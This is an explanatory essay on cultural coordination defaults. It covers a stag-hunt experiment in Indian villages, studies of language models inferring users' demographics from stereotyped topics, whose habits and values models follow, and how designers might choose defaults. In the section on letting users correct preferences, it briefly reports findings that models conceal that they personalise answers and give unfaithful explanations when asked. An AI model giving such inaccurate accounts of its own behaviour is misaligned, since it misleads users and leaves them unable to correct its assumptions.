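*Cultural impediments to learning to cooperate* (Brooks, Hoff and Pandey, 2018) reports an experiment in ten villages in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. According to *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor*, a Brookings commentary on the experiment, 122 men took part, some from high castes and some from low castes once treated as untouchable. Each man played five rounds of a stag-hunt game with a man of the same caste status and five with a man of the other status. The players never met, and each knew only that his partner was a high-caste or low-caste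 man from his village.

In every round, each player received six tokens, worth a rupee apiece, and decided whether to invest six or two. His gain or loss depended on what his partner did:

| | Partner invests six | Partner invests two |
|---|---|---|
| Player invests six | +4 | −3 |
| Player invests two | +1 | +1 |

Both players do best if both invest six, and earlier experiments with American students had found that fixed pairs nearly always learn to do so. Pairs of low-caste men also learned to, with the share in which both invested six rising from 27% in the first round to 67% in the fifth. Pairs of high-caste men and mixed-caste pairs showed no such trend. In the final round of a pairing, both men invested six in 73% of low-caste pairs, 50% of mixed-caste pairs and 32% of high-caste pairs.

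High-caste and low-caste men differed most after a loss. When a player had invested six and his partner only two, 71% of low-caste men invested six again in the next round, compared with 42% of high-caste men. Once both players had invested six, about nine in ten did so again, whatever their caste.

Brooks and colleagues think that many high-caste men took the loss as an insult that called for retaliation, while low-caste men took it as a misunderstanding. They asked other men in the region about stories in which one person harms another for unclear reasons. In three of the stories, 37% of high-caste men said they would respond aggressively, compared with 17% of low-caste men. Wealth and education did not explain the gap in the game, and the gap was even larger among men who lived in mud huts. Trust did not explain it either, since high-caste men were slightly more willing to trust each other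 in a separate game.

The experiment did not vary the men's attitudes to honour, so, as Brooks and colleagues accept, it cannot prove that those attitudes caused the difference. Caution is another possible explanation. In a single round, investing six earns more on average only if the partner is more than 57% likely (4 in 7) to do the same. In the first round, 53% of high-caste men invested six, just below that threshold, compared with 68% of low-caste men.

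Caution is a poorer explanation for giving up early, though. Suppose a player loses in the first round and tries six once more. If his partner joins in and both carry on, he earns 3 rupees more than by playing safe in each of the four remaining rounds, or 12 in total. If his partner doesn't join in, the player ends up 4 rupees worse off. Trying again therefore earns more on average if the chance that the partner joins in is above 25%. The difference between castes was already large in the second round, so the high-caste men who gave up then were either very pessimistic about their partners or cared about something other than the money.

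In this experiment, pairs from the same culture did not always do better than mixed ones. High-caste men coordinated least well with each other, and the researchers suggest this may be because they expected better of men of their own status. Camera, Gilmore and colleagues, in *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures*, also found that playing across cultures can improve results in a stag-hunt game between Chinese and American participants. An agent that imitates its partner's culture could therefore copy a habit that makes coordination harder.

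In all these games, one player can lose while the other gains. In a matching game, both players lose equally from a mismatch, so neither has an obvious reason to feel insulted. But many everyday mismatches are one-sided. Someone who waits an hour at the wrong station may be angry with the friend who went home. They might be just as angry with a machine, but none of these experiments tested that.

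A person's choice after a failure is therefore weak evidence of their default, since they may have lost patience with the agent. The agent has no reputation for revenge to protect, so it can still repeat the cooperative choice after a loss, as most of the low-caste men did.

### What assistants infer about their users

Language models already infer characteristics of their users, often without being told to. Researchers have found that models respond to first names, dialect and topics of conversation. These inferences matter for coordination because a model that infers a user is British, elderly or Japanese may then act on what it has learned about such people.

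Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested three small open-weight models that are now about two years old. They generated 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user gave an introduction, then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or their own character. Some users stated their age, gender, race or social class, while others said nothing about themselves. Some asked about neutral things, such as bread, and others about things the researchers linked to a group by stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian users.

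The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity which group the model has assigned to the user. They also measured which group the model gave the highest probability when completing a sentence about the user, and asked it questions whose answers should depend on the user's background.

When later questions were neutral, the models mostly retained what users had told them. After six questions, every model still rated the user's stated social class as the most likely in at least 99% of conversations. Gender was retained less reliably, and the figure fell to 69% for Google's Gemma 2. Probe accuracy stayed above 90% throughout for Meta's Llama 3.1 but fell to 67% for age in OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI.

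When users said nothing about themselves, all three models inferred who they were from stereotyped topics, particularly their gender and race. For several groups, the topics outweighed what users had said about themselves. For example, after a user who had introduced himself as a man asked about clothing design, Gemma 2 began treating him as a woman.

Because the users were simulated, the experiment measured how often a model followed a stereotype, not how often the stereotype would have been right about a real person. It therefore cannot show whether such guesses would pass the 78% threshold. Errors may also be more common for some groups than for others. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite work by Kantharuban and others in which models recommended neighbourhoods and colleges, and the recommendations matched users' actual neighbourhoods and colleges less closely for Black users than for white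 users.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that conclusions about how models treat a group depend on which cue researchers use to signal it. An assistant tested with users who state their nationality may therefore treat users with names typical of that country differently. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that conversation topics can stand in for a user's background even when nobody has mentioned it.

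### Language and the stated country

As a cue to a user's defaults, the language of the exchange has an advantage over a name or a topic. If somebody writes to an assistant in Japanese, both know which language they are using, so it is part of their common ground in Clark's sense. A user may not know that the assistant has drawn a conclusion from their surname. Language can also affect the choice directly, as when a page of vertical Chinese text changed where some of Göbel's students began to count.

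Many languages belong to several countries with different habits. An assistant that receives a message in English cannot tell from the language alone whether 03/04 means March 4 or April 3. Spelling helps somewhat, but a person who writes "colour" may live in Canada, where people use both date orders.

Language and nationality also affect a model's output differently. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reports that models give different interpersonal advice when they write in a person's native language than when they only receive a description of the person. The paper also cites Bulté and Terryn, who found that changing a prompt's language and cultural framing brought models' answers on surveys of values only slightly closer to people's.

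Stating the country helps more, but not everywhere. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) had several generations of GPT models answer questions from international values surveys as someone from a particular country would. For 19 to 29% of the countries and territories, this brought the answers no closer to those of residents, or moved them further away. These models are old, and the paper warns against assuming that survey answers predict how a model behaves in everyday use. Still, the failures resemble those of Jackson and Xing's players, who knew their partner's country but not what people there would do.

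### The charge of stereotyping

A model that knows exactly what members of each group usually choose could still treat individuals badly. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) argues that language models adapt to a user's culture at the expense of what makes the user different from others in it. The researchers compared how models behaved with no information about a user, with an explicit profile, and with a conversation in which the same facts came up gradually. They used GPT-5 to play the users in 2,000 conversations about careers and investments, and acknowledge that this could distort the results for the closely related GPT-5.1.

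The same thing happens in the example of populations A and B. When an agent recognises a member of B and switches from option 1 to option 2, it gains a match with the 70% of B who choose option 2 but loses one with the 30% who choose option 1. The people in that 30% have reason to complain that the agent treated them as typical members of their group, and identifying the group correctly does not answer that complaint.

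A stereotype can also be true on average but too weak to act on. Suppose that 20% of B's members mention a certain dish to the agent and only 8% of A's members do. If 70% of partners come from A, someone who mentions the dish has a 52% chance of coming from B. That is up from 30% but below the 60% the agent needs before it switches to option 2, because the cue is only 2.5 times as common in B as in A.

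Several weak cues can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. If an agent hears six cues that would each multiply the odds of B by 2.5, and treats them as independent, it will multiply the odds by about 244 and be almost certain of B. But if all six cues come from a single interest in cooking, they are little more evidence than one. In the same way, a long conversation about one stereotyped hobby could make a model overconfident about a user's background.

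Defenders of adaptation can reply that the person in a matching game wants the agent to predict them. Nobody is worse off when an assistant correctly guesses that they write the day before the month. The objection is stronger when the guess affects advice, such as which neighbourhoods or colleges to consider, because it can narrow the options a person hears about. Neplenbroek and colleagues also cite evidence that users whom a model assumes to be men receive longer and more detailed answers. A model that keeps one estimate of its user's identity will use it for both purposes, so a guess that helps it match date formats may also make its advice worse.

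An agent can often learn a user's defaults without guessing their group. A user who types 25/04/2026 has shown that they write the day first, whether they are British, Brazilian or an American who has lived abroad. A phone's regional settings and the user's earlier choices in similar situations are equally direct evidence. With this evidence, the agent doesn't have to infer defaults from a group, which is where Jackson and Xing's players went wrong.

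### Letting users state or correct a preference

Users can also say what they want. A stated preference ("if we get cut off, I'll ring you") is more useful to the agent than a stated nationality, because it applies to this person whatever others in the group do. Stating it also takes the user little effort if the agent remembers it. If an agent always plays option 1, a member of B matches it 30% of the time, and a single correction would raise that to nearly every time for someone with a steady habit.

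But the correction has to last. If a model can lose track of a stated gender within six questions, it might also lose track of a stated preference. Neplenbroek and colleagues counteracted the stereotypes by using their trained probe to push the model's internal activity back towards the identity the user had stated. This worked well, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. Software can store simple preferences outside the model and check them before every relevant action.

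People also cannot correct an assumption they don't know about. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, Kantharuban and others found that when users ask, models do not disclose that they personalise their answers, and give unfaithful explanations. Users therefore cannot rely on an assistant's own account to discover its assumptions. It would be better to show the assumptions on screen, for example in a line that reads "Dates: day first", which the user can change.

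People also find many of their defaults hard to state in advance, such as which way they step aside on a pavement, how long they pause before speaking, or which square of a grid they would tick. Most would find a questionnaire about such things absurd. An agent can ask about the few defaults where a mistake would be serious and learn the rest by watching.

Neplenbroek and colleagues think that a model should ideally stay fairly neutral about users who have not described themselves. But an assistant that is neutral about its caller still has to ring back or wait, and if it always does the same thing, it will suit some populations better than others, whether or not anyone meant to favor them.

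## Which population's defaults language models follow

Unless someone chooses the defaults of an assistant built on a language model, they come from the text the model learned from and the way its developer trained it afterwards. To find out whose habits models pick up, researchers have had them play matching games and compared their answers to questions about values with those of people in many countries.

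### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city's set has 14 questions, each with a short list of options. One Nottingham question lists five times of the week, such as Friday lunchtime and Saturday night. Another lists Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Players had to pick any option, guess what a partner had picked, or try to match the partner. The models received each question 90 times, with the options in three different random orders.

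The researchers scored the answers with the normalised coordination index. If *n* players answer a question that has *m* options, and *n*₁ of them choose the first option, *n*₂ the second and so on, the index is:

index = *m* × [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + *n*₂(*n*₂ − 1) + … ] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

The part after *m* is the match rate between two different players drawn at random from the group. Multiplying it by the number of options puts lists of different lengths on one scale, where 1 is the expected score from random choice. With five options, the highest possible score is 5, and a score of 2 means two players match 40% of the time.

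The table shows the average scores when players were trying to match. In the "local" columns, the models had an extra instruction to think like someone from that city.

| Players | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, local | Nottingham | Nottingham, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | | 2.18 | |
| Llama models (Meta) | 2.24 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| Qwen models (Alibaba) | 1.92 | 2.80 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

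Models from the same company agree with one another more than with other companies' models, so these scores overstate how well models coordinate. When the researchers pooled the answers of seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, the models still did about as well as people in Amsterdam but much worse than people in Nottingham.

Models and people differed most when the instructions only asked them to pick something. People then scored 1.12 in Amsterdam and 1.20 in Nottingham, barely above chance, while the two families of models scored between 1.77 and 2.21. The models' answers matched one another's well above chance, even though the instructions didn't ask for matching answers.

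### The cues that models use

Models rely heavily on the order of the options. On the question about states, they almost always chose the first option. They often explained such choices by saying another model would probably do the same. But the researchers had shuffled the options, so the first one could be Florida for one player and Nevada for another. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, quotes a model that reasoned similarly, choosing Alpha over Beta because it came first both in the alphabet and in the description.

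More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, often wrote a longer justification and still chose the first option. In Nottingham, it also favoured options in the middle of some range, while people used a wider variety of cues. One question there offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime, while most people guessing what a partner would pick chose 2000.

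The local instruction told a model that it was from Nottingham, that its partner was a human from Nottingham, and that it should choose what the two of them would like to do or have. The standard instruction said the partner was another language model. Because the local version changed the partner and the place and added advice on how to choose, the experiment can't show which change helped. On the question about times of the week, models with the local instruction almost always chose Saturday night, as people had, and scored 4.74.

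Local knowledge can also lead a model to choose an answer that is too obscure. With the local instruction, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest football club won the league. It also chose red from a list of colours because the club plays in red. Somebody from Nottingham could know both facts and still choose 2000 as the year.

### Agreement among models is not agreement with people

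As with the match rates of the Israeli and Chinese students, similar scores do not show that two groups would match each other. On the question about states, people who were trying to match scored 2.88, mostly by choosing Florida. Models told to pick the option least like the others scored 2.86, mostly by choosing Ontario, the only option in Canada. If the rest of each group spread their answers evenly, these scores imply that about three-quarters chose their group's favourite. A person and a model would then match about 11% of the time, compared with 58% for two people and 20% for two players choosing at random. Even if everyone who rejected their own group's favourite had chosen the other group's, the match rate would have been at most 43%.

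Another question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People scored 4.33, which means that at least 86% of them chose money. The models scored 2.71 and most often chose chocolate. When the researchers told the models to pick the odd one out, their score rose to 3.25 because many of them switched to nothing, which at most 14% of people can have chosen.

Aharon and colleagues ran one check that combined people and a model. They drew 50 answers from people, 50 from GPT-oss-120B and 50 from the two together, and compared the index for the combined sample with that for people alone. The table shows the difference when players were trying to match.

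| Instruction to the model | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| Choose the option least like the others | +0.01 | −1.04 |
| Consider uniqueness, centrality and similar principles | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| Think like a local | −0.09 | −0.49 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a person and the model would match. Suppose that half of the combined sample came from people. A pair drawn from it then consists of two people a quarter of the time, two copies of the model a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. If P, M and X are the scores for these three kinds of pair:

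combined score = ¼P + ¼M + ½X

With the standard instruction, the combined score in Nottingham was 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31, which gives X = 1.53 − ½M. Copies of the model should match one another at least as often as chance, so M is at least 1 and X is at most about 1.03. A person paired with the model would therefore have done at best about as well as two players choosing at random, while two people scored 2.18.

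With the local instruction, X is 2.29 − ½M. If copies of GPT-oss-120B agreed with one another about as often as the Qwen or Llama models did, X would be between 0.96 and 1.14, which is still close to chance. These estimates are rough because samples of 50 are small, but they suggest that the local instruction helped the model match people much less than it appears to in the first table.

The instruction to choose the odd one out did almost no harm in Amsterdam. By the same method, X there is about 1.6 or 1.7, not far below the 1.85 that people achieved. The instruction did the most harm in Nottingham. A designer therefore can't assume that an instruction that works on one set of questions or in one city will work elsewhere.

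Models match people well when a simple spatial rule settles the problem. The Bargaining Table game resembles the game of circles and squares that the Israeli and Chinese students played, but each player owns one of the squares and the circles are discs worth points. If the players assign a disc to the same square, that square's owner gets the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. The discs have different values and each player wants them, so this is not a matching game, but players still need to predict each other. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of 93 students. These pairs earned about 61 points in total, compared with 51 for pairs of students. An agent that gave each disc to the nearer player did better, earning 66 or 76 points with the students depending on which side it played.

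Aharon and colleagues warn that the gains from the local instruction reflect "a given population's salience, not a universal human one". The human answers they used were collected before 2011 from small groups in two cities. A model that matched those answers perfectly might still do badly with people in Nottingham today, and would have no particular advantage in Lagos.

### Newer models and American partners

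Aharon and colleagues' main analysis used models from 2024 and 2025, with results from GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions as a supplement. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and eleven smaller models in two-player games with up to ten options. They rotated the labels so that a model could not succeed by always taking the first option. The two newest models came close to the best possible result in most kinds of game. However, every model played only against copies of itself, and was told so, so the results don't show how well it would match a person.

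For *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name something of a given kind, such as a city or a flower. They published the answers, so the models and people can be compared directly. One group of each was trying to match a partner. Two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, two different models 53%, and two Americans 31%.

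For four of the twelve topics, people and models had the same favourite: blue, rose, pizza and honesty. The table shows the other eight.

| Topic | Americans' favourite | Models' favourite | Americans who gave the models' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete | Michael Jordan (28%) | LeBron James (37%) | 21% |
| Car maker | Ford (47%) | Toyota (98%) | 23% |
| City | New York (50%) | Paris (53%) | 23% |
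| Disease | Cancer (51%) | Influenza (33%) | 5% |
| Shape | Square (49%) | Circle (63%) | 23% |
| Letter | A (73%) | E (50%) | 6% |
| Month | November (36%) | January (51%) | 29% |
| Positive number | 2 (33%) | 1 (79%) | 22% |

Averaged over all twelve topics, an agent that always gave the models' favourite answer would have matched 31% of these Americans. They matched each other at the same rate, so the agent would be as good a partner as a stranger from the same country. An agent that gave the Americans' own favourites would have matched 49%, so a designer who left the choice to the model would lose 18 percentage points.

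Some of the differences have simple explanations. The participants took the survey on 24 November, which probably made November stand out to them, and the models had no such cue. The models' answers may also reflect the published research on these games, in which participants most often chose 1 as their positive number. The models also chose 1 most often, but the Americans in this experiment preferred 2.

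The models' answers do not look especially American. Lionel Messi ranked second among the models' answers for athletes but wasn't in the Americans' top five. Paris and Toyota might be better coordination choices than New York and Ford in much of the world, but nobody asked people in other countries the same questions. The models' favourites could suit some population well, or they could be a blend that fits none.

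Telling the models that their partner was a person changed the rate at which copies of the same model agreed by less than one percentage point on average. That doesn't show whether their answers became more like people's, because a model that switched from always answering Paris to always answering New York would agree with itself just as often.

Sometimes a model's default is clearly local. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an amateur experimenter gave 75 short prompts to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told them to match one another. One answer they converged on was "Springfield". The experimenter, who is from Norway, wondered whether there was more to this than the cartoon *The Simpsons*. A reader replied that more than 30 American states have a town called Springfield.

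### Whose values models express when nobody chooses

Most research on the culture of language models concerns values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* is the best-known early study. It tested five GPT models, released between 2020 and 2024, on ten survey questions and placed their answers on a map of national values. All five were closest to English-speaking or Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's.

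When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country, its average distance from the real answers fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell to 0.36 for Jordan but rose to 2.43 for Finland, where the model's default answers had already fitted. Designers who add a country to every prompt should therefore check whether this makes the answers worse for countries where the model was already doing well.

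Newer models still lean individualist. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan the gap was reversed, because the models treated Japanese users as more collectivist than surveys suggest they are.

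The exact size of these gaps means little. Two other language models scored the advice, and their scores correlated only moderately (0.58). The benchmark for each dilemma was a single survey question, so advice about an arranged marriage, for example, was compared with attitudes to divorce. The ranking of countries and the exception for Japan are more informative than the averages, since a general flaw in the scale would affect all countries alike.

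The developer's country may matter as well. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with ErnieBot, a Chinese model, and found that the two models expressed different cultural outlooks. A person who switches assistants may therefore get different defaults without asking for them.

Values only loosely predict choices in a matching game, though. A model could answer questions about religion as a Finn would but pick the town an American would find most obvious. Studies of values show that training leaves a model closer to some populations than to others, but a designer still has to test the choices the agent will make.

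### Does the model change with the language?

A multilingual model might follow the right population by itself if people wrote to it in their own languages. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, in seven languages and 13 combinations of language and country. They used a scale from 0 to 1 to measure the distance between a model's answer and the spread of local people's answers. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each change to the prompt reduced this distance, with negative numbers where the distance grew.

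| Model | Local language only | Model told the user's country | Model answers as a person from there | Model predicts what a person from there would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Using the local language alone changed the models' answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on the same scale, but brought them almost no closer to those of local people. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, and cut GPT-5.4's distance from local people's answers by about a fifth. This is useful for coordination, because an agent in a matching game needs to predict its partner but doesn't have to share the partner's opinions or pretend to be from the same place.

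Other studies disagree about how much the language of the prompt matters. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) concludes that the prompt's language can significantly steer models towards the opinions of a particular country. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English and Chinese prompts on a standard set of cultural dimensions and found few significant differences for most models. GPT and DeepSeek each differed between the two languages on two dimensions. The paper suggests that models may answer everyone from one common profile.

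Jeripity Venkata found that the direction of the language effect depends on the model. When prompts in both languages stated the user's country, Claude's advice was more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. A company that switched its assistant's model could reverse the effect of its users' language without noticing.

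Language makes a clearer difference to tasks that need local knowledge. In *CulturALL* (2026), models answered 36% of questions correctly in English and 44% in the original languages. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scored how well answers to 1,623 Arabic prompts suited Arab culture, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 scored 3.92 on the Arabic prompts, 3.26 on English translations and 3.07 on Chinese ones. Machine translation may have removed some cultural cues, but Arabic speakers who often switch to English would lose the same cues and get less suitable answers.

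Health advice can also change with the language of the prompt. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated a case of depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when it was described in English than in Chinese.

Language also affects how models coordinate with each other. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) had pairs of models play games in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. In a game where both players want to match but prefer different options, talking helped Llama 4 Maverick in Vietnamese, but in English and Arabic the model often did slightly better without talking.

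Many languages are spoken in several countries, so a model that followed the prompt's language would still need to choose whose defaults to match. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) distinguishes four possible targets: the people of one country, everyone who speaks the language, Americans, and the whole world. The first two are nearly the same for Danish but very different for English. Wedgwood and colleagues also ask whether speaking a language should count as evidence of a person's values, and leave the question open.

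### When the agent changes the people

The earlier calculations mostly treat a population's defaults as given. An assistant that millions of people use every day can change them.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics tied to their own culture, with and without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. They also led the Indian participants to write more like Americans, in both style and content.

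This experiment is small and doesn't show whether the effect lasts once the suggestions stop. But the two findings could reinforce each other. If an assistant suits Americans better, more of them will keep using it, and a company that looks at its users will see a majority whose defaults the assistant already serves well. People it serves badly either leave or learn to write as it does, which makes the minority look smaller.

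Ballestero and colleagues found that two copies of a model trying to give different answers still gave the same one 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Users who ask a model for an unusual idea may therefore often get the same one, which is another reason to expect people's choices to become more alike.

The reply is that coordination depends on similarity. Suppose that 70% of a public comes from population A and 30% from population B, with the same choice shares as before, and that its members meet at random. Members of A match a stranger 59% of the time and members of B 44%. If everyone in B chose as A does, both figures would rise to 68%, a gain of 24 points for B and 9 for A, so the minority would benefit more from a common default. If everyone chose as B does instead, both groups would match 58% of the time, and A would lose just one point.

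This is a good argument for defaults that matter only because people need to match, such as the order of day and month. But many defaults matter to people for other reasons. Many Welsh speakers, for example, would strongly disagree with Lewis that it matters little which language their neighbours speak. The participants in the writing experiment were not trying to match a stranger's answer, so when the Indian participants drifted towards American style, they lost some of their own style without coordinating any better.

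People can also have different defaults with strangers and at home. Someone may write dates year first at work and day first on a birthday card. An agent that nudges people towards a common default in public therefore need not do so in their private writing, but if it helps with both, it would have to know which kind it was helping with.

Aharon and colleagues point out that their method for steering a model towards a population's sense of what stands out could also be used to manipulate people or make their choices more alike. A company that knows which option seems obvious to a group can use that knowledge to match the group's choice, but also to put its own product in that position.

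### Whom to match

Matching the majority usually produces the most matches and requires the least work from designers. It also applies the same rule to everyone, which some people will consider fair in itself. But every system that followed this rule would fail the same minority, and a loss that seems small in one product can add up over a lifetime.

The answer also depends on which population the designers count, because the majority of a company's users, of a country's residents and of the writers of a model's training text may all have different defaults. A designer who leaves the choice to the model has in effect chosen defaults shaped by its training text and the developer's later training, which no population agreed to and which may not match those of any community.

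The agent could also match the people present. In a room with three members of A and seven of B, A's share is below the 40% at which option 1 becomes the better choice, so the agent should play option 2, even if most of its users elsewhere come from A. This gives a minority its own defaults wherever its members gather. It does little for someone from B who is alone among members of A, and it requires the agent to judge who is in the room, which risks stereotyping.

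An agent could also serve each group in turn. If it plays option 1 on 70% of occasions and option 2 on 30%, in proportion to the groups' sizes, it matches 62% of A's members and 42% of B's. Overall it matches 56%, compared with 65% when it always plays option 1. The match rate rises 12 points for B's members and falls 18 for A's. Taking turns gives each group some recognition but produces fewer matches, because nobody knows whose turn it is.

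The problem disappears if the agent announces the turns and people pay attention. A bilingual railway station can begin its announcements in Welsh one hour and in English the next, because passengers hear at once which language comes first. Announced turns suit choices in which the order or the honour matters, such as whose language comes first. They suit a robot in a corridor much less well, because people in a hurry would walk into it even if a sign explained that it kept left in the mornings and right in the afternoons.
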